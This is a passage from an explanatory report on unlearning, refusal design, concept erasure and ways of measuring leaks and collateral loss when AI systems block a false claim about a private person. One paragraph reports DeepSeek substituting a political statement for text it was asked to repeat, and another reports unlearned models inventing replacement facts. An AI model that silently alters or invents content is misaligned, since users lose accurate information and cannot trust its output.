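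DUMIC then looks for a minimum cut, a set of facts that includes at least one from every chain and has the lowest total weight. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it. The developer then uses an ordinary unlearning method to remove the target and the chosen facts.

The researchers tested this on two open models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each. They compared removing the minimum cut, removing only the targets, and removing every supporting fact the search had found. In each cell below, the first number measures how thoroughly the chains were broken. A chain scores 1 if the model now gets one of the chain's facts wrong. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact has fallen. The second number is the share of nearby questions that the model still answered the same way.

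| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO with a retain term | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma, NPO with a retain term | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

Removing everything that supported the targets ruined Gemma. With gradient ascent, it no longer gave its earlier answer to any nearby question and scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this but left many of Gemma's chains partly intact. One likely reason is that the search kept only 1,376 chains for Gemma, compared with 2,794 for a separately built reference network. On Qwen, combining the cut with NPO came much closer to what Clara would want.

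The second number understates the loss of true content because Wang and colleagues excluded the supporting facts from the nearby questions, so deleting the name of Ron's father would not count as damage. Confidence is also a poor measure of how much a fact matters to people. In Clara's family, a cut chosen by confidence might remove the name of Felix's mother because the model's confidence in it is lower, although Felix may be the person who most needs the chatbot to get it right.

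The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. Averaged over the unlearning methods, the score for broken chains on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The researchers ranked the targets by their number of known supporting chains, so the larger lists also contained different kinds of facts. Still, a company with thousands of requests cannot assume that later deletions will work as well as the first.

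### Facts with many connections

A fact can be hard to remove even if no other fact strictly implies it. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with questions about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010, and about Harry Potter. They call a fact entangled if it has many connections to the rest of what the model knows. For the senators, they estimated these connections from Wikipedia, linking people and things that appeared together in the articles. Each question then received a score:

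entanglement = Σ (mentions of n in the question) × 0.85^(steps from n to the nearest central figure)

The sum covers every person or thing n that the question names, so a question that names several prominent senators scores higher than one about an obscure committee member.

Before unlearning, the four models, which had 2.7 to 13 billien weights, answered high-scoring questions correctly more often than low-scoring ones. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.51 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). One unlearning method, which retrains the model to give generic continuations, lowered them to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a retain term made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the most entangled facts became slightly more likely to disappear. Shah and colleagues suggest that such facts share weights with many others in the forget set, and that gradient ascent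 repeatedly damages those weights.

The paper warns that information about a well-documented public figure may be harder to delete than information about a private individual. Its results support this for only one of the two methods. The reversed correlations are also weak, accounting for at most about 6% of the variation in the answers, and the score depends partly on how many names a question contains. A more useful result for someone like Berg is that, after gradient ascent, the entangled questions were also more likely to get invented answers in place of the lost facts, much like the scandals that models made up about Britney Spears after unlearning.

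### When a refusal gives the answer

An operator who gives up on deletion can have the chatbot refuse to answer instead, but if it refuses only questions about Berg's depression, the refusal reveals the secret.

Researchers found the same problem in databases that answer statistical questions about confidential records. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest. A program called an auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of the numbers.

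If the largest number were 8, the auditor could answer, because the user would not know which number it was or what the other two were. If the largest were 5, all three would have to be 5, so the auditor would refuse. Because no other combination leads to a refusal, a user who understands how the auditor works learns all three numbers from the refusal.

Kenthapadi (2006) writes in his doctoral thesis that earlier research had overlooked this, and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. He developed a remedy called simulatable auditing with Nina Mishra and Nissim. The auditor must use only the questions so far and the answers already given to decide whether to refuse, without looking at the secret data behind the new question. The user could make the same calculation, and so learns nothing from a refusal. In the example,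 the auditor has to refuse to give the largest number whenever the sum is 15, even if the numbers are 2, 4 and 9 and a truthful answer would be harmless.

The same reasoning applies to the question "Has Anna Berg had treatment for depression?"

| The truth | Refuse only if the answer is yes | Refuse in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| She has | Refusal | Refusal |
| She has not | "No" | Refusal |

Under the rule in the middle column, a refusal reveals that Berg has had treatment. The rule in the right column prevents this, but it also withholds a true and harmless "no" from the user whenever Berg has not had treatment.

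Refusing in only some of the harmless cases gives partial protection. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that Berg had treatment. The chatbot always refuses if she did, and refuses in a share s of the cases in which someone like her did not. After a refusal, the chance becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × s)

If the chatbot refuses in 5% of harmless cases, a refusal raises the chance from 10% to 69%. If it refuses in 50% of them, a refusal still raises the chance to 18%. The chance stays at 10% only if the chatbot refuses in every harmless case.

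A chatbot can also lack the information. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert studied systems that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", or refuse to answer, using job applicants' illnesses as an example. They assumed that the system never lies and that the user knows the list of secrets and the rules for refusing. Under those conditions, the system sometimes has to refuse even when the honest reply would be "I don't know". They also proved that removing any of these extra refusals from their design would make it unsafe.

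The safest rule for a chatbot depends only on the question, such as refusing every question about a private person's mental health. The rule must also cover people who never asked for protection. If the chatbot refused only for people who had requested a block, and most of them had something to hide, a refusal would still be a strong hint. An input filter can refuse based on the question alone, but a precise output filter reveals more because it blocks only answers that contain the secret.

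### Neither confirming nor denying

Government agencies have used this kind of refusal for decades. The US Department of Justice traces its legal recognition to a 1976 case about whether the CIA had to admit its ties to a ship called the Glomar Explorer, which is why Americans call it a "Glomar" response. Agencies also use it to protect individuals. According to *Greenspan vs USA* (2025), a US lawsuit document, the FBI answered a request for records about other people with what it called a standard response that "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist".

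The procedure resembles simulatable auditing. The US National Archives' information office (OGIS, 2024) explains that an agency giving such a response ordinarily does not search for the records, so its reply can't depend on what a search would have found.

ICO's *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, from the UK's information regulator, quotes a tribunal's explanation that authorities must be able to refuse to confirm or deny even when they hold nothing, because otherwise refusing would amount to admitting that they hold something. In one case, the Greater London Authority refused to confirm or deny holding information about whether the mayor had an official car. The regulator accepted this because either answer could help someone who wanted to harm him. Jersey OIC's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* requires authorities there to give the same response to every request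 for a certain type of information, whether or not they hold it.

DOJ's *FOIA Exclusions* explains that in some criminal and national security matters, agencies that wanted to be consistent would have to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist for such a broad range of requests that it would greatly limit public access to records. The ICO also tells authorities that in most cases they should be able to say whether they hold the information.

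How much users lose when a chatbot refuses to discuss a whole subject depends on the subject. They lose little if it refuses every question about the mental health of private individuals, since it rarely has reliable information about that. They would lose much more if it refused every question about criminal convictions, including those of politicians and company directors, to hide one conviction that a court had barred it from mentioning.

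### Why false claims are different

If every fact in K is true and every rule in R is valid, only true statements follow from them, so the false claim that a court convicted Berg of fraud cannot. The model may hold other falsehoods that support the claim, such as an invented release date from prison, but deleting those removes no true content either. When existing tools suppress true content while blocking a false claim, they do so because they are imprecise.

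True facts can suggest a false claim to someone who applies a rule that has exceptions. For example, the rule that a father's wife is his child's mother would give the wrong answer if Eva were Clara's stepmother. A model that associates people at fraud trials with fraud may likewise say that Berg was convicted when she only testified. Deleting her testimony would remove one source of this error, but it would also remove the fact that explains why she was at the trial. It makes more sense to add that she was a witness.

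A chatbot doesn't have to hide that a claim is false, so it can answer "no" instead of refusing. This becomes risky if it also has to hide true claims of the same kind. Suppose a chatbot denies every false rumour about people's depression and refuses to comment on the true ones. Users would soon learn to read a refusal as a yes. The tribunal quoted in the British guidance made the same point, that issuing denials lets a later requester draw the obvious conclusion when no denial comes. To protect people about whom health rumours are true, the operator may therefore have to stop correcting false ones. Berg's fraud case avoids this conflict only if the chatbot doesn't have to hide other people's real convictions.

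### Is it enough not to state the claim?

Deep unlearning is arguably too strict a standard. A provider needs to stop its chatbot from stating that Eva is Clara's mother, but does not have to make this impossible to infer. The legal duties in the known cases mostly concern particular statements. Users can often find the supporting facts elsewhere, so deleting them from one chatbot may protect Clara very little. Under deep unlearning, her request could also erase information about her father's marriage and her brother's mother.

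This objection is convincing for most claims. Wu and colleagues' definition treats a derivation through ten obscure relationships the same as one through two obvious ones, although few users would ever work out the longer one. It also doesn't depend on whether the supporting facts are public. The definition is therefore more useful as a description of what would be lost by keeping a claim completely secret than as a standard every provider should meet.

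The objection is less convincing if the chatbot itself draws the conclusion. If a user asks who Clara's father is married to, and then whether that woman is Clara's mother, a chatbot that answers "yes" has stated the claim. An output filter could block that last answer and still let the chatbot name the wife, but its refusal would have to avoid revealing the secret. If users can draw the conclusion themselves in one step, whether the chatbot should give them the facts depends on how sensitive the claim is and whether they could have found the facts elsewhere. A chatbot that names the clinic where Berg spent six weeks, when no public source does, has in effect revealed her depression, even if it never uses the word.

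A refusal that reveals the claim is harder to excuse on these grounds. The chatbot has not stated the claim, but the user can learn it without other facts or a long derivation. The operator also chose the rule for refusing and can change it without deleting anything about Clara's family or Berg's career.

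## What else is lost when a person or concept is erased from a model?

Concept erasure tries to remove more than a single fact from a model, such as everything it has learned about gender or about a celebrity's face. It has two main forms. One removes a concept from a model's internal signals so that later stages cannot easily use it. The other stops an image generator from drawing a certain thing or person. Neither was designed to block a claim about Anna Berg, but researchers have measured the side effects of both in detail. Almost all of this evidence comes from open models.

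### Removing a concept from a model's signals

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a model's internal representation of a text by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to guess something about the text, such as whether a biography describes a woman. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest change to the numbers that would remove everything a linear classifier could use to make that guess.

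They proved that this happens exactly when the average list of numbers is the same in every group. One half of the proof is short. A linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's average, so groups with the same average list also have the same average score. Training penalties are normally convex, so variation around that average score cannot lower the expected penalty. The classifier therefore does best by giving everyone the same score.

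The method, also called LEACE, changes each list of numbers x to

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average over everyone, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the direction in which the groups differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This change moves the data the least, in average squared distance, of all linear changes that make the groups' averages equal.

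#### An example with eight people

Suppose a model represents each of eight people by two numbers. The first is 1 if newspapers reported on a trial involving the person and −1 if not. The second is 1 if a court convicted the person and −1 if not. The developer wants to erase information about convictions from the model.

| People | Before | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convicted, in the news | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
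| One convicted, not in the news | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |
| Anna Berg: not convicted, in the news | (1, −1) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Three not convicted, not in the news | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |

LEACE subtracts half of the second number from the first, then sets the second to zero. The subtraction is needed because convicted people are in the news more often, so their first number would otherwise still be higher on average. Both groups now average (0, 0), and a linear classifier trained in the usual way gives all eight people a 50% chance of having been convicted. The average squared change is 1.25, compared with 2 if the developer had set both numbers to zero.

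The information is still there, however, because the four kinds of people have four different first numbers. A program that learns "0.5 or −1.5 means convicted" is right every time, and LEACE does not protect against nonlinear rules like this one. Even a cut-off at zero, chosen by hand, sorts six of the eight people correctly. Training would not find this cut-off, because the penalty for the two people far on the wrong side cancels the gain from the other six. The cut-off wrongly classifies Berg, one of those two, as convicted.

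This is a serious side effect for someone in her position. Before the erasure, the second number encoded that no court had convicted her. Erasing the concept of conviction removes that information, just as it would remove a record of a conviction, so the model loses part of what it needs to deny the claim.

The erasure also damages the permitted information about news coverage. It shrinks the gap in the first number from 2 to 1 between the three convicted people who were in the news and the three unconvicted people who were not.

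#### When two concepts go together

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when a forbidden concept and a permitted one are associated. If linear classifiers can still detect the permitted concept, an erasure cannot hide the forbidden one both across the whole population and within each group. In the example, someone who knows which four people were in the news can pick out Berg with a cut-off at 1.

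Their alternative, TC-LEACE, hides the forbidden concept only within each group, so it leaves the news coverage intact and makes all four people in the news identical. Anyone can still guess that a person in the news was convicted, which is right for three of the four but wrong for Berg.

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays, trying to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while leaving a collapsed lung detectable. Of the images with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung. In the scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The tube scores are for an attacker who knows the diagnosis.

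| Representation | Detecting the hidden tube | Detecting the lung, linear classifier | Detecting the lung, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.870 | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| After LEACE | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.897 |
| After TC-LEACE | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.903 |

On the data used to set up LEACE, a linear classifier trained to detect the tube scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. A developer who ran only that check would have concluded that the tube was hidden. LEACE also impaired linear detection of collapsed lungs much more than TC-LEACE did, without hiding the tube any better.

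How much erasing a concept harms a language model's performance depends on how much the model relies on that concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of biographies in BERT, an older language model, a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They then erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing parts of speech with an older method raised the error to 3.24.

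Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts than parts of speech. A claim about one accountant is about as narrow as a concept can be, and a developer using LEACE to isolate it would need the same kinds of contrasting examples as for refusal training.

### How an image generator forgets a person

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise. At each step, it uses the prompt to predict which part of the current picture is noise, then removes a little of that noise. Its cross-attention layers link the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. Suppose a developer wants the model to stop drawing Bill Clinton.

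ESD, the method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) propose in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trains the model to steer away from the name. It takes a half-finished picture x and has a frozen copy of the original model predict the noise twice, once with the name as the prompt and once without a prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the name's contribution. A second copy then learns to produce

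new(x, name) = old(x, no prompt) − η × [old(x, name) − old(x, no prompt)]

With η = 1, the name pushes the picture away from Clinton's likeness as strongly as it used to push towards it. The training takes 1,000 steps and needs no photographs. The side effects depend on which weights the developer changes. Other artists' styles changed little when the researchers erased Van Gogh's style by changing only the cross-attention layers, but changing the remaining layers instead also removed features of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

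Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate the new weights directly, in less than a minute. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices W that translate the numbers for a word, c, into signals for drawing. The developer supplies a list of concepts to erase, each with a replacement c*, and a list of concepts to keep. UCE finds the W that minimises

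Σ ‖Wc − W_old c*‖², over the erased concepts + Σ ‖Wc − W_old c‖², over the kept concepts

The first sum makes an erased name behave like its replacement, and the second keeps the preserved names from changing. The replacement is usually more general. In *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, "celebrity" replaces "Leonardo DiCaprio". UCE could erase 100 of 1,000 artists with little general damage, but with 500 erased, a standard score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1.

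MACE, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *MACE*, works in three stages:

1. In the prompt "Bill Clinton playing guitar", the model's numbers for "playing" also carry traces of Clinton. MACE solves an equation much like UCE's so that the surrounding words behave as if the prompt named something more general.
2. For each person, it trains a small add-on to the weights, using eight generated pictures. The add-on weakens the link between the name and the part of the picture that shows the person. Training concentrates on the later steps, because an early, blurry portrait could still become Bill Clinton or Bill Murray.
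3. It merges all the add-ons into one set of weights, again by solving an equation.

The researchers tested MACE on 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw recognisably, erasing 100 and keeping 100. They then used a face-recognition program to try to identify the people in the new pictures.

| Model | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% | 93.9% |
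| MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |
| MACE without the focus on later steps | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the add-ons simply averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |

MACE made about one in ten portraits unrecognisable among the celebrities it was meant to keep. The last version erased its targets almost perfectly but also ruined about two thirds of the portraits it should have kept. In the same test, UCE preserved other people much less well once it had to erase more than ten people. ESD's pictures for erased names often contained no face.

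Newer methods do less damage to other people when only a few are erased. *TEA* (2026) edits the part of the generator that processes the prompt. With one celebrity erased, recognition of the others fell from 89.8% to 89.7%, and with ten erased it fell to 82.6%. Fewer than 1% of pictures of the erased people were recognisable. GLoCE, another method, gives each erased person a separate module that stays switched off unless the picture starts to show that person. It left the other celebrities nearly unchanged, but with five or ten people erased, 5.2% of pictures of the erased people remained recognisable.

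### Which other pictures get worse

Testing a hundred other celebrities gives an average, but some may be affected much more than others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that an image generator uses much of the same machinery to draw every face, so removing one person can easily alter others. When an existing method, AdaVD, erased Bruce Lee, a standard measure of change was 13.11 for pictures of Tom Cruise and 6.68 for Marilyn Monroe. The paper's own method reduced these to 5.89 and 3.29 by separating what is specific to Lee from what faces have in common. Sondej and Yang proposed a similar remedy for facts in language models.

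EraseBench, the benchmark in Amara, Humayun and colleagues' *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), tests for damage where it is most likely. After a method erases "cat" from Stable Diffusion, the benchmark tests whether the model can still produce tigers and cheetahs. After a method erases Van Gogh's style, it tests pictures in the style of Cézanne. It also tests one half of a familiar pair, such as "sun and moon", after the other half has been erased. A separate model, CLIP, checks whether each picture matches its prompt.

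| Model | Erased objects still recognised | Similar objects kept | Similar artists kept | Other half of a pair kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least damage, but it left the erased objects recognisable in more than 40% of pictures. The damage was greatest for artists' styles. When Receler erased an artist, the share of pictures that matched a similar artist's style fell from 69% to 23%.

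A picture can pass this test and still be worse than the original model's. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have been unaffected. They generally preferred the original model's version to UCE's for quality and found fewer distortions in it. Amara and colleagues also added close relatives of the erased cat, such as "tiger" and "panther", to the list of concepts to keep. Pictures of these relatives improved but remained distorted, and the cat gradually came back as the list grew. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found a similar tension between limiting side effects and resisting prompts designed to bring the concept back.

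*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on 79 kinds of object in different sizes, colours and materials, but not on people. CLIP recognised the concepts that should have survived in 92% of the original model's pictures, but in only 53% to 67% after erasure. The losses were greatest for the concepts closest to the target. For example, when the target was "blue couch", none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

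Erasing a broad concept often failed to remove its narrower members. For example, models still drew bicycles after "vehicle" was erased. In eight of the eleven broad categories, pictures of the members still showed the erased category at least 80% of the time with every erasure method.

Some of the erased object's properties also moved to other things in the picture. After "bench" was erased, a model asked for a wooden bench and a bird drew a wooden bird. Across such prompts, the share of pictures in which the wrong object took on the property rose from 35% to between 52% and 61%. If a language model did the same, erasing Berg's employer from its account of the trial could lead it to attribute the employer's conviction to Berg. This is speculation, because the experiment covers only pictures, but a developer could test for it by asking the model who was convicted.

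Other side effects depend on the wording of the prompt. *UnHype* (2026) reports that its method for erasing nudity partly suppressed pictures of naked mole rats, nude-coloured lipstick and an anatomy textbook. Similarly, the language model that had unlearned the Challenger space shuttle disaster produced gibberish about the Dodge Challenger. More varied training prompts seem to help. In *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), erasing ten celebrities with many different prompts for each, instead of the name alone, improved both the erasure and the pictures of 15 other celebrities.

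*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) found that erasing an object mainly damaged closely related concepts. The damage from erasing an artist's style was more spread out, so a list of similar artists would miss more of it.

### How far the comparison with claims goes

Erasing a likeness is a form of entity-level blocking. MACE succeeds if the model can no longer draw Bill Clinton, even at events that really took place. A claim-level block would stop a picture of Anna Berg in handcuffs but allow one of her at her desk. The generator would have to refuse to draw Berg and handcuffs together while still drawing each separately. The nearest test of this is the blue couch, where the methods failed on a blue chair.

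Images also can't convey a denial without text. A realistic image of Berg in handcuffs suggests that the police arrested her, but no image of her alone can convey that they didn't. Experiments on image generators therefore can't measure how much erasure suppresses corrections.

The two kinds of system also differ in what can replace the blocked content. An image generator can draw an unidentifiable person instead of Clinton, and the picture will usually be harmless, though the choice of replacement can affect the result. In *SELECT* (2025), choosing a separate replacement for each celebrity instead of always using "a person" raised one method's combined score for erasing and keeping from 82.0 to 88.0, but lowered MACE's from 87.3 to 86.3. A chatbot can remove an accusation by replacing Berg with "a person" in a sentence about a conviction, but replacing her with a colleague's name would accuse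 the colleague instead.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested erasure methods on pictures of an erased celebrity together with one who should remain. Such pictures come closer to an ordinary answer about a trial, which may mention both Berg and her employer. Most existing methods either changed the whole picture or failed to remove the target. The paper's own method and two others mostly changed only the erased celebrity.

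Some of these methods do not work even on other image generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE cannot work on autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. UCE works on any design with the right kind of link between text and image. For video, *EraseSAE* (2026) erased one celebrity at a time from the open generator HunyuanVideo and checked four others for damage. It reports little interference between them. It also reports that two simpler methods left the target recognisable in many frames. None of these papers describes a commercial service that uses erasure to protect a real person.

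The tests also use famous people, because erasure can be measured only if the original model could draw the person. A generator has probably never learned what an obscure accountant like Berg looks like, so someone who wanted a fake picture of her would have to supply a photograph. Changing what the model draws in response to her name would not stop them.

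## How should the trade-off be measured?

A company that blocks the claim "A court convicted Anna Berg of fraud" needs to know how often the claim still gets through and how much true content the block also suppresses. It needs a separate score for each, because in a single accuracy score a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other.

The leak rate is the share of target claims that get through:

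leak rate = target claims that still reach users ÷ target claims the system would produce without the block

The collateral rate measures collateral suppression, and each kind of surrounding content needs its own:

collateral rate = permitted answers that the block removes or spoils ÷ permitted answers the system would give correctly without the block

To test an output filter, the company can write sentences of each kind and run them through it. Refusal training and unlearning change the answers themselves, so to test them the company has to ask the model the same questions with and without the block.

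### Why one average is not enough

Suppose the company tests a filter on 1,000 permitted answers and gets these invented results:

| Permitted content | Answers tested | Wrongly blocked | Collateral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials and corrections of the claim | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Berg's testimony | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Her other biography | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Other people called Anna Berg | 50 | 4 | 8% |
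| Other people's fraud convictions | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Unrelated subjects | 750 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The filter blocks only 3% of answers on average, but it blocks every correction. The company could lower the average to 1.7% by adding another 750 unrelated answers, without improving the filter. Similarly, on the unlearning benchmark SUITE, one model's average fell by only four points although it had lost every correct answer in the group nearest the target.

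The distant groups still belong in the test. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made two open models unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, one set at a time. When Llama 3.1 8B unlearned through gradient ascent, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose on average to 5.2 times its earlier value for the passages it was meant to forget, 3.8 times for other passages on the same subject and 2.4 times for passages on other subjects. In a multiple-choice test of the same models, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Damage was greatest for the target passages by both measures, but it looks much milder when measured by accuracy than by perplexity.

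Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning, using features such as the similarity between the passages to forget and those to keep. Their best predictor explained roughly 70% to 80% of the variation in damage on unseen subjects in one of their settings. A company could use such a forecast to decide which groups to test most thoroughly, but it would still have to run the tests.

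### What happens when the claim is rare

Test sets usually contain many examples of the target claim, but real conversations rarely repeat it. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, of which 100 repeat the claim about Berg, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 95 conversations that repeat the claim and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct.

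Now suppose the filter acts only on the 1,000 conversations that name Berg, including all 100 that make the claim. These conversations are harder to judge because they are so similar, so the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the other 900.

| | Filter on every conversation | Filter only where her name appears |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations it checks | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims it stops | 95 | 95 |
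| Permitted conversations it blocks | about 10,000 | 45 |
| Share of its blocks that are right | 0.9% | 68% |

The second filter's false-alarm rate is 50 times the first's, but it blocks far fewer permitted conversations. It still blocks 45 of the 900 permitted conversations about Berg, or 5%. If 60 of those 900 correct the rumour and all 45 blocked conversations are among them, users lose three quarters of the corrections.

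The first filter's overall rate of 0.1% is almost no evidence of how often it blocks permitted conversations about Berg, because a filter that blocked all 900 of them could have the same rate.

A filter restricted to her name also misses claims that identify her in other ways, and the table leaves these out. If ten of the 100 claims call her "the accountant who gave evidence", the filter never checks them. It stops 95% of the other 90, so the leak rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

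### How many tests are enough?

A block that makes no errors in testing may still make some in use. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of denials, it will still pass 300 independent denials in a row about 5% of the time. A perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 1% after 300 tests, or nearly 14% after 20. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true rate after a perfect score is three divided by the number of tests.

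Comparing two blocks takes more tests than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between collateral rates of 3% and 5%, a company needs about 1,500 answers from each system for every group it wants to compare. It won't have 1,500 independent facts about an accountant, so a report on her case should include the raw counts and a warning that small differences mean little.

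Rewording the questions does not solve this problem. Twenty facts in 15 wordings each make 300 questions, but the model may fail all 15 wordings of one fact for the same reason. The test then gives much more evidence about the effect of wording than about how the model handles other facts.

Wording matters much more for leaks, because one successful question is enough to reveal the claim. If each of 15 wordings had an independent 2% chance of revealing it, at least one would succeed 26% of the time. For this reason, SUITE counts a fact as forgotten only if no question reveals it.

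With a single claim, this rule gives only a yes or a no, and the answer depends on how many questions the testers try. A more informative report would give a leak rate for each kind of attempt, such as direct questions, translations, insinuations and questions that invite a bare "Yes", and state whether any attempt succeeded. The collateral rate should stay an average over single attempts, since an ordinary user asks once rather than trying 14 other wordings to get a correction.

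The test questions must also be new to the model, because questions used in training can hide damage to its other knowledge. In one experiment by Peleg and colleagues, after unlearning with the method NPO, the model's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on retained questions that were part of its training but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions about equally close subjects.

### Compare settings, not just methods

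Every block can be made stricter. A filter has a threshold, and unlearning has settings for how strongly and how long to train. A stricter setting usually lowers the leak rate and raises the collateral rates, so each method produces a curve. These invented results show why a single point can mislead:

| Leak rate | Corrections lost with filter A | Corrections lost with filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% |
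| 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 1% | 40% | 15% |

Filter A is better for a company that can tolerate a 10% leak rate, and filter B is better for one that needs a rate of 1%. If A were tested at its loosest setting and B at its strictest, the results would mostly reflect the difference in settings.

Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 settings to draw such curves for seven unlearning methods on eight benchmarks, which took roughly 2,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips. They summarised each curve by the area under it, where 1 means full forgetting with no loss. Their method averaged 0.95, and the best of the others averaged 0.90. The area is useful for comparing methods in research, but a company runs only one setting, so it should decide which leak rate it can accept and compare the methods' collateral rates at that level.

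How several scores are combined can also change the ranking. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) scored eight unlearning methods on forgetting, privacy (whether an outsider can tell that the model once trained on the data) and general usefulness. GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting, the highest of the eight, but 0.003 for privacy and 0.79 for usefulness. It came last because the paper combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest value. It would have come second with an ordinary average of the same three scores.

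### What counts as a loss?

Counting refusals is the simplest measure, but it misses cases where a model omits or replaces true content without refusing. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked commercial models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages word for word. Some answers left out passages, and others began repeating the page but stopped partway. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". The reported refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9% exclude these answers and therefore understate how often the models failed to reproduce the text.

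For Berg, testers could write down the facts that a good answer to each question should contain, and then sort the answers into these categories:

| Result | Example when a user asks about Berg's part in the trial |
|---|---|
| Correct | "She gave evidence as a witness." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this person." |
| Omission | An account of the trial that leaves her out |
| Cut-off or unreadable answer | "Anna Berg was a" |
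| Invented replacement | "She was the judge." |
| New accusation | "She bribed a witness." |

All but the first add to the collateral rate. The last should also be counted separately, because it harms Berg in the same way as the target claim. A leak rate would miss it because that rate counts only the fraud claim, not a bribery claim. A company that measured only leaks could therefore report success while its chatbot falsely accused her of other crimes.

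Some common tests cannot separate these categories. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that a model that picks the wrong answer in a multiple-choice test may have lost the fact, changed its preference between the options or lost the ability to write sensible text. It found that models put through unlearning methods such as NPO did about as well as others on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but substantially worse when they had to write their own answers.

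Scores based on shared words are no more reliable, because a denial can share almost all its words with the claim. Dorna and colleagues tested one such score, ROUGE, on 30 models that had learned certain facts and 30 that had not. It ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it in 79% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of their 12 measures reached 95%.

#### Comparing with the unblocked system

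A wrong answer counts as a loss only if the system would have answered correctly without the block. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions about Berg's career correctly before unlearning and 30 afterwards. It has lost at least a quarter of its correct answers. Reporting all 70 wrong answers as losses would overstate the block's effect, because the model already answered 60 questions incorrectly before unlearning.

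The totals may also understate the loss. If the model lost 16 correct answers and gained six by chance, it would still go from 40 to 30, but the collateral rate would be 40%. Testers therefore have to compare the answers question by question. They should also run the unblocked model twice. If four of its 40 correct answers are wrong the second time, about four of the 16 losses may not be due to the block.

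### Errors by automatic judges

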